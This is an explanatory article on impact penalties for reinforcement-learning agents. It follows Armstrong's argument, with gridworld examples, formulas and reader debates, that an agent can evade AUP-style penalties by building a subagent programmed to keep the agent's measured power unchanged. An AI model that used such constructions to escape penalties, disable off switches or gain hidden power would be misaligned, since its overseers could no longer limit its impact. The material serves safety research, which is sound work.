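# Evading impact penalties by building subagents

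## Impact penalties, baselines and what each one measures

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from this reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, too much. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, so any reward function will leave things out, but an agent that does little beyond its task should do little harm to whatever the designers forgot. Impact is hard to express as a number, however. Several of the best-known proposals compute it from what the agent itself could achieve next, so an agent that can build a second agent may be able to keep that number near zero while the second agent changes the world a great deal.

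### Why designers want a low-impact agent

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual example, in which an agent must get from one point to another as quickly as possible and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends on speed and has no term for the vase, so the agent walks through it, although going around would take only a moment longer. The designers could add a term for vases, but they would then need terms for the carpet, the cat and everything else in the building, and they would discover what they had missed only when the agent damaged it.

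A flat ban on irreversible acts fails for a different reason. An agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, and the ban would forbid this however high the reward. A penalty can be outweighed by reward. Suppose, for illustration, that going round the vase reduces reward by 0.05, breaking something incurs a penalty of 0.3, and making the omelette gives a reward of 1. The agent then spares the vase and breaks the eggs, as the designers wanted, without their having to list vases or eggs.

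*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a further argument, which explains why so much of this literature is about abilities. It treats writing a reward as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. This works only if the agent can still earn the better reward. A factory robot that has already smashed an expensive machine gains nothing from a corrected reward that involves the machine. Since the correct reward is unknown, the paper proposes having the agent preserve its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, which should usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

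### Notation

A is the agent under the penalty, and $R_0$ is its task reward, also called the primary reward. Each standard term below has an example from a room with a door and a vase.

- A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment: A stands three squares from the door and the vase is whole.
- An *action* is what A does in one turn: step left. The *noop*, written $\varnothing$, is the action of doing nothing for one turn.
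- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state: always step towards the door.
- *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three turns from now is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$.
- $V_R(s)$ is the best expected discounted total of reward $R$ that A can get from state $s$. If $R$ pays 1 on reaching the door, then $V_R = 0.729$ from three squares away.
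- $Q_R(s,a)$ is the same total when A has to take action $a$ first and can act as well as possible afterwards. If A wastes a turn on the noop, $Q_R(s,\varnothing) = 0.9^4 = 0.656$.

Both $V_R$ and $Q_R$ describe ability, meaning the score A would get if it set out to maximise $R$ from that point on, whether or not it ever does. An *auxiliary reward* is a reward $R$ that A is not instructed to pursue and that designers use only to measure how much A's abilities have changed.

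With a penalty in place, A maximises

$$R_0(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, D(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the *baseline* (the state with which the actual one is compared) and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalties that matter most here share one general form:

$$D(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_k w_k\, f\big(V_k(s_t) - V_k(s'_t)\big).$$

The index $k$ runs over whatever the designers have chosen to track, such as a set of auxiliary rewards, and $w_k$ is a weight. The difference inside the brackets is A's *excess power* with respect to $k$, which is how much better A could achieve $k$ from the actual state than from the baseline state. The *value-difference function* $f$ turns this difference into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues, who introduced the general form, subtract in the other order, so their functions appear here with the sign reversed. From here on, a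 positive difference means that A has gained power and a negative one means that A has lost it.

### Three ways to measure a change

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the proposal of Turner and colleagues, tracks a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary rewards and takes the absolute value, $f(d) = |d|$. It therefore penalises gains and losses alike:

$$D_{AUP}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_R(s_t) - V_R(s'_t)\big|.$$

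Turner and colleagues write the penalty with $Q$ instead, as the sum of $|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)|$ over the auxiliary rewards. In a deterministic world, and with the last noop as the comparison, the two versions differ only in scale and in any auxiliary reward that A collects on that turn. In the room with the door, a step forward instead of a noop changes A's ability by $0.729 - 0.656 = 0.073$. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the same step changes it by about 0.004. A discount factor close to 1 therefore matters in practice, because with a low one the penalty punishes A for walking about.

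They also divide the penalty by $\sum_R Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, A's total ability if it does nothing, so that the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards cancels out. This makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In their test worlds, the episode ends and every auxiliary value falls to zero when A reaches its goal. The scaled penalty is then 1, so A's net reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$, and with $\lambda$ above 1 it never finishes. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, say the natural way to tune the weight is to start with it so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes the task. They point out that this relies on the agent changing smoothly from useless to harmful as the weight falls, with a safe and useful range in between, and nobody has shown that this always happens.

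Turner and colleagues defend penalizing A for becoming more capable with the example of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off for correction. Hiding somewhere in the factory would leave A far more able to pursue every auxiliary reward than being switched off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. Turner first proposed AUP in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected to the absolute value. The reader argued that a shutdown button might be a supervisor's signal, which A should leave alone, or a mere obstacle, which A should remove. A penalty on every gain treats the two cases alike and may make A settle for worse solutions than safety requires. The choice of $f$ becomes important later because a subagent can evade a penalty on gains much more easily than a penalty on losses.

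Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, tracks states instead of rewards and counts only losses. For each state $x$ of the world, let $V_x(s)$ be how reachable $x$ is from $s$: the best expected value of $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps A needs to get there and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. Then $f(d) = \max(-d, 0)$ and

$$D_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t),\, 0\big),$$

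with $S$ the set of all states. Krakovna and colleagues designed it to replace a cruder measure, which looks only at whether A can still get back to the baseline state. That measure jumps to its maximum at the first irreversible act and stays there, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Take a room with three vases, ignore A's position, and leave out discounting. There are eight states, since each vase is whole or broken, and all eight are reachable while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for 7/8. The cruder measure gives 1 in both cases.

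AUP and relative reachability are closely related. Suppose the auxiliary set contains one reward function per state, equal to 1 on arrival there and 0 otherwise. If A can collect each reward at most once per episode, AUP's values become reachabilities, and the two measures differ only in the choice of $f$. A designer could combine either $f$ with either list.

Twenty billion questions works differently. Naiff and Goel trace it to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The designers pick an enormous number of variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and A has to keep their expected values close to what they would be in the baseline. With $\phi_k$ for the $k$-th variable, one simple version is

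$$D_{20BQ}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_k w_k\,\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_k(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_k(s'_t)]\big|.$$

Naiff and Goel themselves write the formula with the expected size of the largest single deviation. Neither version contains a maximum over policies, so the formula depends on what the world is like and not on what A could do in it.

### Three states to compare with

A measure needs a baseline, and most of the early progress on impact penalties came from noticing what goes wrong with the obvious ones.

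The simplest is the *starting-state baseline*, which sets $s'_t = s_0$, the world as it was when A began. It works if only A changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world where this isn't so. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. A is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so A is penalised for a change it didn't cause. To avoid this penalty, A takes the sushi off the belt. More generally, this baseline gives A a motive to stop other people's irreversible changes, and Krakovna and colleagues call the resulting behaviour interference.

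The *inaction baseline* removes that motive. Here $s'_t$ is the state the world would be in had A done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so there is no difference to penalise. But suppose A's task is to rescue a vase from a second belt, where it will break when it reaches the end. A lifts the vase off and collects the reward. Once the vase breaks in the baseline world, the actual world differs from it by one intact vase, and any measure that penalises this difference does so every turn. A can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, so it has a motive for *offsetting*, which here means undoing the good effect of its own task as soon as it has the reward.

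Offsetting can be desirable. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door on its way out to buy groceries and should then close it. They worry more about offsetting in the long run, when an agent tries to reverse a change that people have already made plans around.

Turner and colleagues' remedy was the *stepwise inaction baseline*, where $s'_t$ is the state the world would be in if A had done nothing on its last turn only. When A lifts the vase off the belt, the penalty compares a vase off the belt with a vase still on it, so A is penalized. On the next turn the vase is off the belt in both states, so A is not penalized again. Because A receives the penalty for the rescue at the same time as the reward, it gains nothing by undoing the rescue later. The sushi causes no problem either, since the belt carries it along whether or not A acts.

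A one-turn comparison misses slow effects, though. If A puts a vase *on* a belt, the vase is still whole a turn later, and by the time it breaks it is a doomed vase in the baseline as well. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*: let both states run on for further turns of noop, and compare the abilities along the way. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ when A does nothing, then in a deterministic world the rollout replaces $V_k(s)$ in the general form by

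$$RV_k(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, V_k\big(I^i(s)\big),$$

where $I^i$ means $i$ noops in a row. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the two branches at one later time step, which is easier to compute and misses whatever happens after that step.

Their example shows how much a rollout can change the penalty. Designers will switch A off unless A disables the switch within two turns, and the only auxiliary reward, $R$, gives 1 for every turn that A is on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch on the first turn is only 1. This is because $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing noop for one turn and then pursuing $R$ optimally, and an agent pursuing $R$ would disable the switch on the second turn. With a rollout, A remains off in one branch and on in the other, so the penalty compares disabling the switch with an actual shutdown and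 equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$.

The stepwise baseline also has drawbacks. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car entering a bend, for which "doing nothing" on the last turn means a crash, so the baseline state is itself a disaster. The baseline also gives no penalty for a turn of noop, which Turner and colleagues counted among its merits. If A does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are identical, so any measure of the difference between them is zero. This holds with inaction rollouts too, and regardless of what else is happening in the world, including anything that A set in motion earlier.

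### Whose abilities the formula counts

Naiff and Goel call AUP and relative reachability *indexical* measures because they define impact by what a particular agent, A, could do. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, adds a superscript to the value, $V_R^A$, as a reminder that the best policy for $R$ in the formula is always A's. Twenty billion questions is *non-indexical* because it refers to the world without singling out any agent in it. If the price on the stock exchange moves, the penalty is the same whether A or a machine that A built moved it.

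The loophole involves a subagent, SA, which is anything that A builds or programs and that then acts in the world with no penalty of its own. $V_R^A$ rises if A could use SA to pursue $R$, so A has reason to build an SA that will not take its orders. $V_R^A$ falls if SA gets in A's way, so A also has reason to program SA to stay out of the way in the one case the formula covers, where A drops everything and pursues $R$. A's measured abilities then stay the same, while SA can collect $R_0$ by means that A could not have used without penalty. (Armstrong assumes that $R_0$ gives its reward when any robot does the task, but adds that SA can carry A there if A has to be present.) Naiff and Goel note that SA need not be a machine, since A might persuade a human to play the same role.

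*Tackling the subagent problem*, a set of preliminary notes on controlling AI systems, explains that forbidding A to build subagents is hard because an imperfect definition of "subagent" leaves A room to build something that falls just outside it. The notes treat this as a general problem, since building a powerful helper is a good plan for many goals. It also tends to get around rules such as a cap on the resources the AI may use or an order to stay in one place, because those rules don't apply to the helper.

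Whether an agent could evade AUP by building a subagent has been debated almost since AUP was proposed. In a 2018 post, Turner argued that creating a powerful successor would be about as impactful as being one, since AUP does not depend on who is to blame for a change. Comments on the post offer several counterexamples. In one, an agent has a real goal so complex that the penalty barely registers progress on it, a second goal that it can attain freely, and a third that lies outside its control. The agent could build a strong maximiser of the real goal that would switch to the second goal "if AUP asked nicely", and its measured abilities would hardly change. In another, the agent evens out the values that the penalty compares by setting up a device that watches it for a hundred turns while it works on seizing control, and delays it by one turn if it departs from the plan.

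Armstrong first stated the argument in full in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), which was online by 12 February and works through it in a small gridworld. A reader said it sounded like a comment they had left under Turner's 2018 post, and Armstrong agreed. Turner welcomed the argument. He wrote that the agent had found a way to make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and that he considered this the main open problem left in impact measurement. More posts followed on 12 and 13 February. On 24 February Armstrong merged the series into the fully illustrated version because he found the earlier posts messy and readers had not understood them.

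His shortest diagnosis is in a comment under the first post. The penalty was meant to keep the expected value of $R$ from changing *on the assumption that A will be an $R$-maximiser*. Once there is a subagent, he wrote, the condition in practice either requires that the expected value of $R$ not change, regardless of that assumption, or requires nothing.

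## The case that a subagent cancels a penalty measured step by step

The stepwise inaction baseline never penalises a turn of noop, which is partly why *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it. Armstrong's argument relies on the same property. Once SA is running, A can choose noop on every turn, and the penalty stays at zero whatever SA does. A can be penalised only on the turns when it builds SA, so it evades the penalty if it can build SA without changing the values that the formula compares.

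### A corridor lined with teleporters

In the gridworld of *Appendix*, a very long corridor separates A from a blue button, and $R_0$ gives a reward of 1 when a robot presses that button. A can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, and can manipulate anything in the eight squares around it. The top of the corridor has an alcove every three squares, with a glowing square at the back of each. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. Teleportation represents great power, which the penalty is meant to keep A from acquiring.

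The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward $R$, which pays a large amount $\Omega$ if the robot is ever on a red button. No path leads to the red button, so A can get there only by teleporting. If A is $k$ moves from the nearest glowing square, the best policy for $R$ takes $k$ turns to reach it and one more to teleport, which gives $V_R = \Omega\gamma^{k+1}$. A starts two moves away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its first step has these consequences:

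| Where the step leaves A | $V_R$ | Difference from a noop |
|---|---|---|
| One move from a glowing square | $0.810\,\Omega$ | $0.081\,\Omega$ |
| Two moves, as before | $0.729\,\Omega$ | 0 |
| Three moves | $0.656\,\Omega$ | $0.073\,\Omega$ |

If $\Omega$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 1, one step towards an alcove gives A a penalty of 8.1, while the whole task is worth at most 1. (With the scaling that Turner and colleagues use, $\Omega$ cancels out and $\lambda$ has to be large instead.) A must therefore stay exactly two moves from a glowing square all the way along the corridor. The alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep, so A zigzags, keeping away from the wall at the shallow ones and close to it at the deep ones. Armstrong notes that if the only alcoves were at the two ends of the corridor, A could not set out with $\Omega$ this large, because every step away from the first alcove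 would lower $V_R$.

So far the penalty works as its designers hoped, since A reaches the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport. But if there are spare parts beside A, it can build SA in a neighbouring square while staying two moves from an alcove. SA is no nearer to an alcove than A is, so A's fastest way to the red button is still to go there itself. $V_R$ is $0.729\,\Omega$ after each building step and would be the same after a noop, so the penalty is zero. Once SA is running, A does the noop for the rest of the episode. SA reaches an alcove in two moves, teleports to the blue button, and earns $R_0$ three turns after it starts.

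The agent does better by building SA whenever walking to the button would take over three turns longer than building it. If the walk takes 30 turns and building SA takes 10, walking is worth $0.9^{30} = 0.042$ and building SA is worth $0.9^{13} = 0.254$, six times as much.

At the end, SA could reach the red button in a single turn. A formula that counted SA's options would give $0.9\,\Omega$, but this one counts A's and still gives $0.729\,\Omega$. Under the stepwise baseline, A could even keep SA obedient with little penalty. An obedient SA raises $V_R$, but while A does nothing, the baseline state contains the same obedient SA, so the two values are equal. A can be penalized for SA's obedience only on the turn when it finishes building SA, or on a later turn when it gives an order instead of doing nothing.

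Armstrong also considers the case where A can't keep doing the noop for ever. A can then step back and forth between two squares that are each two moves from an alcove. If the penalty covers only gains, SA can take A apart, with A's help. If it also covers losses, SA can first commit to teleporting to the red button within two turns of a request from A, and then take A apart. Assuming the request takes a turn, A is still three turns from the red button, so $V_R$ is still $0.729\,\Omega$. A never makes the request, but the formula depends only on what would happen if it did.

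Once switched on, SA might block A's path to the alcove, which would lower $V_R$ and trigger a penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong prevents this by giving SA a program: "On your first two turns, do nothing. After that, do what you please." An A that heads for the red button at once would then meet no obstacle, and an A that does nothing just waits two more turns for SA to start. Armstrong also checks the case where the red button is right next to SA. A needs at least one turn to finish SA, and SA needs another to step onto the button. In his layout A can walk there in two turns anyway, so it gains nothing from SA's position.

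### The construction in general

The corridor has one auxiliary reward and a convenient layout. In his 13 February 2020 post *In theory*, Armstrong asks whether the trick works for any set of auxiliary rewards. He separates the smallest penalty that a cleverly designed SA must incur from the penalties for each practical step of building it. To isolate the smallest penalty, he supposes that A can build SA in one action. He concedes that his argument is most open to criticism on the practical steps.

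A builds SA and programs it to observe what A does on the next turn. If A has switched to the best policy for some auxiliary reward $R$, SA dismantles itself. Otherwise, SA follows a policy $\pi_{SA}$ that pursues $R_0$.

Now compute the penalty for building. $Q_R(s,\text{build})$ is the value of building SA and then pursuing $R$ as well as possible. In that hypothetical future A switches to the best policy for $R$, SA dismantles itself, and A carries on as though it had never built anything. Therefore

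$$Q_R(s,\text{build}) = Q_R(s,\varnothing)\quad\text{for every } R\in\mathcal{R},$$

and every term of the penalty is zero. What A actually does next is nothing at all, so SA does not dismantle itself and goes off to pursue $R_0$.

A reader of *Appendix* explained the asymmetry behind this, and Armstrong agreed that it was part of the explanation. A computes its own abilities by imagining that it has a different goal, but it treats SA's program as a fixed part of the world. A can therefore choose a program for SA that responds in the right way to each goal A might imagine having.

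The argument needs several assumptions:

- *SA can tell what A is pursuing.* Armstrong assumes that A can make its policy visible to SA.
- *SA can restore the situation.* Dismantling has to leave A as well placed as a noop would have. Armstrong adds that SA doesn't have to dismantle itself, provided it can help or hinder A just enough to bring $Q_R(s,\text{build})$ back to $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$. If building used up resources, SA has to make up for them.
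- *SA's real work must not serve an auxiliary reward too well.* While SA follows $\pi_{SA}$, the expected amount of each $R$ must not exceed $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$. Otherwise A's best way to get $R$ would be to sit still and let SA work, and the formula would register a gain.
- *SA's program can depend on what A did earlier.* In the comments on *Appendix*, Turner accepted this as valid, but he wanted it stated openly, because it adds to A's repertoire the power to write such programs and to make requests of SA.

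The third assumption limits what SA may do. It has to hold for everything A could try while SA is acting, including waiting one turn, letting SA act, and only then pursuing $R$. Armstrong thinks it very likely that some policy satisfies the condition, since SA need only be worse for $R$ than A would be if it pursued only $R$. He says the difficulty is finding one that is also good for $R_0$. That is easy when the auxiliary rewards have little to do with the task, as in the corridor, and harder when they cover much of what SA might do in the world.

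### Whether SA can hit the value exactly

Armstrong says SA could act in ways ranging from as helpful to A as possible to as unhelpful as possible, and it would be surprising if none of them left A exactly as well off as it would be without SA. He doesn't prove that one of them does. SA's available policies might be so coarsely spaced that one helps A too much and the next hinders it too much.

Randomising fills the gap. Let $U_+(\pi)$ be the expected total of $R$ when A follows policy $\pi$ and SA helps, and $U_-(\pi)$ the total when SA hinders. Suppose SA helps with probability $p$ and hinders otherwise, and A cannot see in advance which it will be. The best that A can do is then

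$$W(p) = \max_\pi\,\big[\,p\,U_+(\pi) + (1-p)\,U_-(\pi)\,\big].$$

If $p$ changes by $\delta$, the expression in brackets changes by at most $\delta M$ for any policy, where $M$ is the largest difference between $U_+(\pi)$ and $U_-(\pi)$. The maximum therefore also changes by at most $\delta M$. With bounded rewards and discounting, $M$ is finite, so $W$ is continuous. If hindering gives A less than it would have had without SA, and helping gives it more, then by the intermediate value theorem some $p$ gives A exactly the same amount as without SA.

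In the corridor, A's value without SA is $0.729\,\Omega$. SA's help might get A to the red button one turn sooner, for a value of $0.81\,\Omega$, and its hindrance might delay A by one turn, for a value of $0.656\,\Omega$. If A learns at once whether SA will help or hinder, $W(p)$ is the weighted average of these two values, and SA must help with probability of about 0.47 to bring it to $0.729\,\Omega$. If A must commit before it knows, $W(p)$ is at most that average, so SA may have to help a little more often.

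This supports Armstrong's guess, but only where SA can do both better and worse than the target. He argues that SA can easily hinder A, because A can make itself vulnerable to SA. Whether SA can help A depends on $R$. If building SA used up something irreplaceable that is required for $R$, A falls short of the target even with the most helpful SA, and some penalty remains.

Armstrong points out that, with many auxiliary rewards, SA has to match the target for only one $R$ at a time, since it can see which one A is pursuing. But A's first move may be the same for two rewards. An SA that sees only the move would have to respond the same way to both, and a single $p$ will not in general match both targets. SA then needs to see A's policy, which makes the first assumption on the list demanding. Dismantling avoids this problem when it fully restores everything, because it returns the value for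 every auxiliary reward to its old level at once.

### The charge of circularity

A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* objected that programs of this type are circular. SA's behaviour depends on whether A is maximising $R$, but it also determines which of A's actions maximise $R$. The reader asked Armstrong either to prove that a non-circular version exists or to use modal logic, which has tools for statements that refer to themselves.

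Armstrong initially answered that A wrote SA's program and so knows how SA would react to anything. A can use this to work out its best policy for $R$, and SA can run the same calculation to check whether A is following that policy. Since the two are cooperating, A could also let SA read its mind. But if the calculation takes SA's behaviour as an input and SA's behaviour depends on the result, there may be no consistent answer. The reader added that mind-reading breaks the usual formal assumption that an agent's reasoning is separate from its environment, but thought something else could have the same effect.

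Armstrong's later answer is better. A can program SA to get out of the way if A starts moving. SA can observe movement without knowing what is optimal, so the definition isn't circular. In the corridor, an A that wanted $R$ would start moving, because setting off at once is the best policy for $R$. If A sets off for the alcove at once, SA keeps clear and $V_R$ is $0.729\,\Omega$. If A does anything else first, SA leaves for the blue button and ignores A from then on, and the lost turn reduces $V_R$ to at most $0.656\,\Omega$.

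The general method is to choose a visible sign, make SA respond to it, and verify that A's best policy for each $R$ includes the sign. Movement works as a sign only for some rewards. If the best opening move for some $R$ is to wait, an A pursuing $R$ looks the same as an A that will do nothing forever, and SA would need another way to tell them apart. The circularity objection therefore does not refute the construction, but it does mean that A must check its signalling rule against every auxiliary reward, and Armstrong does this only for simple cases.

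### Why the program comes before the body

*In theory* states that, in practice, A must design the policy before building the robot around it, rather than build a general-purpose robot and then give it the right policy.

This is because $V_R$ depends on the best thing A could do next. If a capable robot with no program stands beside A, A could program it to pursue $R$. The formula counts that option even though A does not intend to use it.

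Suppose an auxiliary reward equals 1 when two robots stand on two buttons at the same moment. A needs five turns to assemble a second robot and one to program it, and the pair then need four turns to reach the buttons. Before A begins, the reward is ten turns away and worth $0.9^{10} = 0.349$. When the second robot is assembled but not yet programmed, the reward is five turns away and worth $0.9^5 = 0.590$. A has gained 0.241 in ability, and the stepwise penalty penalizes this gain as it accumulates, because each assembly turn brings the reward one turn closer than a noop would have.

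Suppose instead that A has fixed the program in advance, and that under this program SA stays idle for six turns if A heads for the buttons and only then takes the four turns to reach its own. With the finished SA, the reward is ten turns away, just as it was at the start, and A's measured ability is back at 0.349. (Keeping it level during assembly as well is harder and depends on the parts and the surroundings.)

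The fully illustrated post gives a matching order of assembly, in which A builds SA without its legs, programs it, and attaches the legs last. Armstrong advises programming SA as early as possible and making the program hard to change, because being able to reprogram a nearly finished SA might itself count as power.

A might not have to be so careful in order to get a low penalty, however. A one-turn comparison charges too little for building SA, just as it does for disabling an off switch, and in the experiments of Turner and colleagues an AUP agent that used it failed the off-switch test. Suppose the world stays as it is while A waits, and no auxiliary reward is ever negative. After a noop, A can still build SA one turn later, so

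$$Q_R(s,\varnothing) \ge \gamma\, Q_R(s,\text{build}),$$

and the gain from building now is at most $(1-\gamma)\,Q_R(s,\text{build})$. With the penalty scaled by A's total ability after a noop, the gains for all auxiliary rewards together come to at most $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ on each building turn. That is 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and only 0.004 at 0.996. With Turner and colleagues' default settings of $\gamma = 0.996$ and $\lambda = 0.67$, ten turns of building would cost A no more than about 0.027 in penalties for gains, compared with a reward of 1 for the task. The bound doesn't cover losses, so it gives no protection to an A that wears itself out or uses up scarce parts in the process.

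### The collapse for every measure

Once the subagent is running, the choice of measure no longer matters. Armstrong at first asked only which measures were vulnerable to subagents. Krakovna pointed out that the baseline also mattered, and he addressed her point in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020).

When A does a noop in a deterministic world, the actual state is the same as the baseline state, so the penalty is zero under AUP and relative reachability. It is zero even under twenty billion questions, although that measure does not refer to any particular agent. If SA doubles the price on the Shanghai exchange while A does nothing, the price doubles in the baseline state too, because SA acts there as well. The only restriction on SA is that it must make sure A can always do the noop.

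Twenty billion questions may even make the building stage easier. An SA that has not yet acted changes very few of the tracked variables, so A may not need a program that reacts to imagined changes of goal. A would incur a penalty only if the variables included something like the position of the spare parts.

A reader of *In theory* asked whether the problem was that the formula does not penalise large changes in $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ from one turn to the next. Armstrong replied that the formula penalises the difference between $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ and the value of the action A takes. In the corridor, SA might reduce A's ability to pursue $R$ from $0.729\,\Omega$ to nothing over a few turns. On each of those turns A takes the noop, so the difference is zero and there is no penalty, however much A's power falls or rises.

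Changing the score or the weight does not fix this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP, replacing the $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions and the fixed $\lambda$ with one that it calibrates as the system runs, to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. If such a method scores an action against doing nothing from the same state, doing nothing gets a difference of zero under any scoring function, so its penalty is zero for any $\lambda$.

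Armstrong restricts the result to deterministic worlds and says that otherwise the penalty becomes a mixture of an impact penalty and a measure of how random the environment is. This happens if the designers simulate the two branches separately and compare the outcomes. If a variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the branches will disagree half the time even when A did nothing in both, so A gets an average penalty of 0.5 on that variable. But AUP as Turner and colleagues define it compares expected values, and so does the version of twenty billion questions given earlier. The expected value after a noop is the same in both branches, so for these measures the penalty is zero in a random world too.

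An earlier version of *In theory* said that SA would then be free to maximise $R_0$ with no restrictions. Armstrong removed the sentence when the same reader asked about it, saying the matter is "a bit more complicated than that". A's penalty is zero on the turns when it idles, but the turn on which it switches SA on has its own penalty. Krakovna replied that inaction rollouts are meant to make that penalty reflect what SA does later. Without rollouts, she wrote, the stepwise baseline misses every delayed effect, which an agent can exploit without a subagent.

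## What a subagent can escape when the comparison is with never having acted

Under the inaction baseline, A cannot bring its penalty to zero just by doing nothing. A never acted in the baseline world, so that world contains no SA and stays the same whatever SA does in the actual one. In the room with three vases, with a penalty on lost reachability and no discounting, SA might break one vase while A does the noop. The penalty is zero under the stepwise baseline, because the vase is broken in both states being compared. Under the inaction baseline, all three vases are whole in the comparison state. Four of the eight states are now out of A's reach, so its penalty is 4/8 on that turn and every later turn.

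When the comparison is with never having acted, building a subagent SA doesn't evade a measure that singles out no agent, such as twenty billion questions. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that such a measure counts SA's actions just as it would A's. AUP and relative reachability, however, measure only what A could do, and SA can change much of the world without changing that. How much SA can do without penalty depends on whether $f$ penalises gains of power, losses of power, or both.

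### Two corridors and a red button

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through these cases in a gridworld without teleporters. A moves one square per turn, horizontally or vertically, and three parts for a subagent lie just to its west. $R_0$ gives a reward of 1 the first time a robot steps onto a blue button in the east. The single auxiliary reward $R$ gives 1 the first time any robot steps onto a red button eight moves from A.

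Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes nine moves and runs right past the red button, while the long one takes 28. Robots can pass only eastwards through a door just west of the blue button. The red button gives no power by itself, but Armstrong suggests imagining that any robot that spends too long near it has a small chance of escaping into the real world.

Nothing moves in this world unless a robot moves it, so the baseline state is always the starting state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A's baseline value is $0.9^8 = 0.430$. In the first case, the penalty covers only gains, so $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$.

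As A walks down the short corridor, it gets steadily closer to the red button. When it is one move away, its value has risen from 0.430 to 0.9, so it incurs a penalty of 0.470 on that turn. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalties on the seven moves up to that square total about 0.99 after discounting, while pressing the blue button two moves later is worth only $0.9^9 = 0.387$. A does better in the long corridor, where it stays at least eight moves from the red button and incurs no penalty. The door helps because an A that arrives from the east cannot go back through it to the red button. But the long walk reduces the reward to $0.9^{28} = 0.052$.

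SA can take the short corridor, which takes nine turns once SA is running. A therefore gains by building SA if construction takes fewer than 19 turns and triggers no penalty itself. If construction takes five turns, the reward is worth $0.9^{14} = 0.229$, over four times what A would get by walking.

On its way, SA passes the same square beside the red button, where its value for achieving $R$ would be 0.9. But the formula measures only how well A could achieve $R$, and A is still at its starting point, eight moves away, with a value of 0.430. The penalty is therefore zero. To add SA's value to the formula, designers would first have to define what counts as a subagent and what it "could" do, which makes little sense if the subagent is just a boulder that A has set rolling down the corridor.

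SA can also help A when A has no penalty-free route. Without the one-way door, the eastern end of the long corridor is within eight moves of the red button. The blue button is three moves from the red button, so when A steps onto the blue button it has a value of 0.729 and incurs a penalty of 0.299 on that turn, on top of the penalties from earlier squares. If A stays where it started and sends SA, it incurs no penalty. Building SA then gives a lower penalty than any other way of pressing the blue button, and A might build it even if the construction carried some penalty.

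A builds SA much as it does under the stepwise baseline, adding the legs last. SA's program again starts with an instruction to do nothing until A is visibly not pursuing $R$, so SA would not obstruct an A that did pursue $R$. The program's second line then lets SA do anything within certain restrictions, whereas under the stepwise baseline SA could do anything.

### What SA must avoid when gains are penalised

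SA must not obey orders that would be useful for $R$. Suppose it is beside the red button and would obey if A shouted "go south!" A's best policy for $R$ is then to shout, which gets a robot onto the button in one turn. A's value is therefore 0.9, and its penalty is 0.470, the same as if A were beside the button itself. Under the stepwise baseline, A could keep an obedient SA with little penalty. Here the baseline contains no SA, so A is penalized for its command over SA for as long as that command gives it extra power. An obedient SA would have to take the long corridor, as A would. To use the short corridor, A has to give up some of its control over SA.

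SA must also avoid bringing $R$ about. Armstrong moves the red button into the short corridor, seven moves from A, so that a robot taking this route has to step on it. A's baseline value is now $0.9^7 = 0.478$. If SA sets off down the corridor, A's best policy for $R$ is to wait, because SA will press the button anyway. A's value climbs to 1 as SA gets closer, and the penalty is 0.522 on the turn when SA reaches the button. If the penalty weight is large enough, SA has to go the long way round. A may still want to build SA, since without the door A would incur a penalty by taking the long way itself.

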